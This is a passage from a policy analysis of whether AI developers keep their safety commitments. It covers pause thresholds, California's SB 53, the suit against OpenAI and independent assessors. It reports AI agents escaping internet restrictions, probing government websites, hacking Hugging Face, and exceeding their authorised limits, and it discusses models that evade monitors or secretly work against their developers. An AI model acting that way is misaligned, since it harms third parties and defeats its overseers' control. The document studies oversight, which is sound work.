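Several firmer duties, including the two promises to delay, depend on a "highly capable" model, which means one that Anthropic concludes has itself crossed the threshold. In November the company concluded that it had met the threshold but didn't name a model that had, so it was unclear which of these duties had taken effect. The promise to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead also covers a model that it will "imminently" develop, and the company didn't say whether it expected to develop one that soon.

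Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and what meeting the threshold implied. McCandlish had promised to report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is following the rule until it says which models count. The earlier removal of the pause is easier to classify. It was an amendment that loosened the rule before its condition was met.

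### Pauses that no threshold required

OpenAI paused work again in September 2026, though no new threshold had been reached. By 25 September it had stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the decision to an agent that had got around restrictions on its internet access during a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

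The framework may have required some of this even without a new trigger. OpenAI had said in *Path to Astra* that safeguards for a model with such abilities must contain unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people, both during development and after release. If GPT-6.1 Astra was also at the Critical level, a tendency to exceed its authority would have been a good reason under the framework not to release it. The September incident came less than three weeks after OpenAI had judged its safeguards for Astra sufficient. That judgement concerned a particular model and its release, so the incident doesn't show that it was wrong, but it does make OpenAI's confidence in its own containment less reassuring.

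Anthropic's delay came at the end of November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei announced the company had moved pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, building restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and replacing outside software with its own. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) adds that the delay could run past January if the safeguards weren't making enough progress.

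Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He argued that six weeks was substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead, unless the rival slowed down too. However, Anthropic could keep improving and selling its existing models.

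Anthropic also introduced a wait of 14 days before a newly trained frontier model can help to develop more advanced ones. The rule has a clear trigger and a precise response, but its effect may be modest. If a new internal model were ready every six weeks and research stopped during the wait, each cycle would lengthen from six weeks to eight. In practice researchers can keep working with the previous model, so they would lose less than two weeks. The wait would be more valuable if Anthropic used it to test the new model and kept the model out of research when the tests went badly. Outsiders would also have trouble checking whether Anthropic had waited, since they don't normally know when an internal model has finished training.

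These steps came 20 days after Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold, but they may not have been a response to meeting it. Amodei presented them as a proactive move to a higher standard. In its policy, Anthropic promised delay only in the two situations that depend on rivals, and said it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The delay is consistent with that statement, but a decision to continue after considering a pause would have been consistent with it too.

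### Whether rules or incidents moved the developers

OpenAI's first pauses began before it had reached any finding about Astra. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its best models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored the work case by case. The two-week pause in training also seems to have come before the finding. On 18 August OpenAI described that pause as finished, so it must have begun by 4 August, two days before the company concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had paused after the incident to strengthen its training systems.

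The company was less willing to make that connection when it announced the pause. It told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had made them more urgent. It told Axios that they were part of a broader tightening of standards as its models improved. Both accounts may be partly true, but the dates suggest that the incident mattered more, and the rule less, than these accounts imply.

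The framework still led OpenAI to place Astra under its strictest controls because of what tests showed the model might do. A threshold can draw attention to a model that hasn't harmed anyone, whereas a company learns from an incident only after something has gone wrong, usually with an existing model. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are a clearer example, since Anthropic built and activated them without waiting for an attack.

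Anthropic's later conduct is harder to explain by either cause. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Three months later, Anthropic delayed its own next model, although its written policy did not require it to. By then it had met its research threshold and was preparing to sell shares to the public, Amodei had publicly called on the industry to slow down, and METR had found that the company was moving faster than before. Any of these might have contributed to the delay.

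Axios also observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. OpenAI had held back a release and some training, and Anthropic later postponed one stage of work on one model. The incidents seem to have prompted OpenAI's broadest stops, while the written thresholds led to narrower precautions for particular models. No written threshold is known to have delayed a finished model's release by much more than a month, so there is little evidence about whether a developer would accept a long delay because its policy required one.

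| Case | Written trigger and response | What the developer did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Safeguards before release if a model might be near a threshold | Activated them for Claude Opus 4 | Followed as written |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, May 2025 | Protection against theft, including by most insiders | Excluded more insiders eight days before the release | Amended as the condition arrived (loosened) |
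| Anthropic's definition of ASL-4 | Thresholds and warning tests before reaching ASL-3 | Dropped the promise in October 2024 | Amended before the condition arrived (loosened) |
| Google DeepMind's cyber alert, 2025 | A response plan when a model comes close to a critical level | Sped up work on safeguards | Followed, by its own account |
| OpenAI's High level, July 2025 and February 2026 | Sufficient safeguards before release | Applied the level as a precaution and added safeguards | Followed, by its own assessment |
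| OpenAI's Critical cyber level, August to September 2026 | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI had specified them | Paused work below a new security standard, then judged its safeguards sufficient | Followed as written or in reduced form, depending on the meaning of "further development" |
| Anthropic's research threshold, November 2026 | The company's own safety plans if AI progress doubles or should soon double | Declared the threshold met on expected progress and continued its plans | Amended before the condition arrived (loosened); cannot yet tell for the new response |
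| OpenAI's training halt and shelved release, September 2026 | No new threshold | Paused work on its most capable models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Outside the five outcomes, unless the Critical safeguards required it |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait, November 2026 | No promise that clearly applied | Moved pre-training to January and limited the early use of new models | Outside the five outcomes |

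## Whether outsiders can hold AI developers to their policies

Until 2026, an AI developer that broke its own safety policy risked little beyond criticism. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the policies they publish. Outsiders can also pressure developers through older laws, inspections by independent researchers, and public scorecards. None of these lets the public refuse a policy change or charge for it, as a lender can when a borrower wants to change a loan covenant.

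### What California's law requires

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, the safeguards that go with them, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally.

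The law lists these subjects but lets each developer choose its own thresholds and responses. The state can then fine a developer that doesn't follow them.

A developer may lawfully weaken its framework before a trigger arrives. It must review the framework at least once a year, update it "as appropriate", and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Suppose a company has promised to pause at a threshold and realises in March that its next model will probably reach it in May. The company can delete the promise in April, publish its reasons and release the model in June. It would break the law if it released the model first and amended the framework afterwards, although the danger to the public would be the same.

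The 30 days also let a company change a rule, act on the change and explain it weeks later. Anthropic's own policy is stricter and requires a new version to be public by the day it takes effect. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", so a company could treat a significant change as a clarification that needs no justification. But a company releasing a new model must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the steps it took to fulfil the framework, which would make a large change hard to hide for long.

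A company can also decide which of its promises the law covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The voluntary policy contains Anthropic's promises to delay development. If the company broke one, California might have no claim under SB 53 unless the compliance framework contained the same promise.

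Only the Attorney General can sue for a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company under these duties earns more than that in a day. A single fine would be a small cost for breaking a commitment that was delaying an important model, though the total could grow if a court found many violations. The law's enforcement section provides for fines and doesn't mention court orders to stop a release.

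SB 53 may do more by getting information out of developers. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They may not make materially false statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks can report a violation to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against them. The public won't see most of this, because the summaries and the employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law.

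### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that these safeguards were meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did apply separate safeguards against misuse by customers.

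OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its view, a High cyber rating calls for these extra safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and that OpenAI's internal safety advisers agreed. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model.

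The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't be sure the new model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests, and an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. The Midas Project also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't think the wording was ambiguous.

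The point about timing seems stronger to me. SB 53 lets a company amend its framework easily, so a company that finds an ambiguity can settle it in advance. OpenAI instead announced the reading that excused it when the rule would have applied. In its defence, OpenAI stated that reading openly, and it had adopted the High rating as a precaution. Companies may stop rounding ratings up as a precaution if they expect a legal dispute each time.

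The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the complaint is publicly known. Without a ruling on what the framework meant, the case belongs under "cannot tell". In a dispute over a merger, either company could have asked a judge to interpret the clause, but under SB 53 the Midas Project has to rely on the Attorney General to sue.

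Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". That is a fair description of the law. But because developers choose their own plans, if California fined OpenAI over a specific safeguard, others would have a reason to make their frameworks less specific.

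### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows the California model and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, it lets developers revise their frameworks, so a company could weaken a rule before its condition was met and then comply with the weaker version.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, beginning in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company had crossed a threshold without declaring it, which fines and published frameworks can't reveal by themselves. But an auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its current policy will pass a company that loosened the policy the month before. To catch that, the auditor would also have to compare versions of the policy and judge whether the company had good reasons for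 the change.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", whatever their own policies say. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, a developer writes a framework with its own risk levels, decides in advance which risks are acceptable, and goes ahead with a model only if the model's risks fall within those limits. The developer may change the framework, but must record what it changed and why, and give the new version to the EU's AI Office.

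A developer can therefore loosen its policy in Europe too, but it can't be sure that the looser policy will satisfy the law. Suppose a company replaces a promise to stop at a threshold with a promise to publish a report. In California it would then only have to publish the report, but the European regulator could still object that the report doesn't reduce the risk. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, large enough to affect a decision about delaying a model. How much this matters depends on whether the AI Office is willing to challenge a developer's technical judgement, which it has hardly begun to do.

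### California's suit against OpenAI

California's SB 53 was of limited use when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, and that state senator Scott Wiener thought it was a mistake that the law didn't cover the attack. Developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. They must report a hack that hurts nobody only if it causes catastrophic damage, or if it involves a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

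The duty to follow a published framework might still have applied. Calvin and Johnston both told Fortune (2026) in July that the models involved seemed to have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, at which the framework requires safeguards during development. OpenAI didn't place any model at that level until September. To win on this ground, the state would have to prove that a model had reached the Critical level weeks before OpenAI acknowledged that any had.

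When California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, he relied on older, more general laws. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", without naming the Preparedness Framework. He uses this allegation to support a claim that OpenAI misled people, so the suit isn't a straightforward attempt to enforce the framework.

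In the unfair competition claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised the public close monitoring and secure test environments while knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring or security. He says the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks.

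A developer can't avoid a deception claim by amending its policy later, because a statement that misled people when they read it remains misleading. But a company that describes its practices accurately, then changes both the practices and the description, hasn't deceived anyone. Anthropic's removal of its pause would be hard to challenge as deceptive, since the policy had always said that the board could amend it. The risk of deception claims also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that had never described its testing as secure would be harder to accuse.

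The public nuisance claim doesn't have that weakness, because a court could accept it even if OpenAI had never published a policy. California argues that unsafe testing endangered businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this harm outweighs any social value the testing had. But courts may not extend nuisance law to AI development. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought such claims would let judges regulate whole industries. OpenAI could make a similar objection, although California's suit concerns the company's own tests more than how customers used a product.

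The financial penalties Bonta seeks are small if a court counts each incident once. The rate is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so 80 violations would cost the two named OpenAI entities $400,000 in total. The penalties would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every person whom OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The most important remedy may be a court order, because a company can pay a fine without changing its conduct, but its board can't vote to change the terms of an order. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments.

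OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident and to its stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). There is some evidence that the problem is shared. Evaluators such as METR had told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions, to keep test models under control (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). Being widespread doesn't make the practice lawful. Bonta had said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

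The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says it has engaged constructively and will continue to share information. No court has ruled on these claims. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to obtain internal documents and question staff under oath, which no developer's policy allows an outsider to do.

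### What outside assessors can see

Inspectors inside a company could learn much sooner than a court whether it was keeping its promises. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of assessments. thezvi describes the terms.

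| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR | Behaviour against OpenAI's intentions in its largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than METR had proposed; a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring is not yet agreed |
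| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for such behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors will see much that outsiders normally can't. Apollo will have unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model, which is closer to checking a conditional commitment than anything in the first phase.

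Apollo's terms for publication are a compromise with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. For example, an employee might tell Apollo that monitoring was switched off during part of a training run. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions, which would tell readers that something was missing but not what it was.

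thezvi welcomed the programme and thought the assessors well chosen, but concluded that it didn't fulfil Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR had wanted to investigate internal incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was less expansive than METR's proposal. Goodfire's part looked to thezvi more like contract work than oversight, and The Information had reported that OpenAI once considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

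The objection most relevant to safety policies is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own, so OpenAI would still decide for itself whether the policy's conditions had been met. An assessor could find that a model tends to evade its monitors without asking whether the model had crossed a threshold, who decided that it hadn't, or which safeguards should have followed.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also regarded the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company, and that he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's commitment. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they knew what kinds of access an investigator needs, though being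 fired may have made them judge OpenAI more harshly.

OpenAI says it designed the procedures with the assessors' input, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the work. It also points out that nobody has yet standardised such assessments. Both points have some merit, since an unrestricted visitor could leak a model's weights or a valuable research method, and a first phase can reasonably be narrower than the final arrangement. But OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord described below, and did not mention Altman's pledge. That makes it harder to tell whether employee-level access is still the goal.

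Anthropic has delivered more on compliance. After an 11-week investigation there, METR published its view on whether the company had crossed its research threshold. METR's researchers could publicly disagree with Anthropic's reading of its own trigger, while no assessor at OpenAI has agreed to examine OpenAI's. But METR published its findings on 5 November, so the investigation must have begun by late August, before Amodei made his commitment. The investigation shows what Anthropic was willing to allow, with redactions, for a single project. It is weaker evidence that outside evaluators now have the continuing, employee-level access he described.

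Assessors also have less legal protection than staff. SB 53 protects certain employees who take concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or colleagues with the power to act. An evaluator who works for METR or Apollo probably isn't covered, so a confidentiality agreement could prevent them from reporting a serious finding to the state. The same provision doesn't list outside assessors among the people employees can safely share information with. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not that was justified, the firings may make their former colleagues more careful about what they tell the new assessors.

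### Scorecards and promises to the White House

Outsiders without special access can compare a company's promises with what it has disclosed. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They studied 16 companies that had signed up in 2023 and 2024 to eight commitments on subjects such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. They broke each commitment into specific criteria and gave credit only for conduct the company had made public.

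The average score was a little over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 may have protected their weights well but said nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. So the scores are better evidence of how much the public can verify than of how many promises companies kept.

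They are also a poor guide to whether companies will keep conditional commitments. Most of the White House commitments applied as soon as a company signed, so there was no trigger to dispute and no dangerous moment when obeying became much harder. A company might publish reports and fund research for years and still abandon a pause that would hurt its business. A low score is more informative, since a company that doesn't document easy promises gives outsiders little reason to trust it with hard ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has published broader scorecards. Its highest grade in December 2025 was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. But the institute grades companies against its own view of good practice, so a company could keep every promise and still do badly.

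On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. thezvi thought it plausible that OpenAI's four assessments satisfied the accord, which suggests that it demands much less than the access Altman had promised 17 days earlier. The accord may still gain some legal force, because a company that falsely claimed in public to be following it could face a deception claim like California's.
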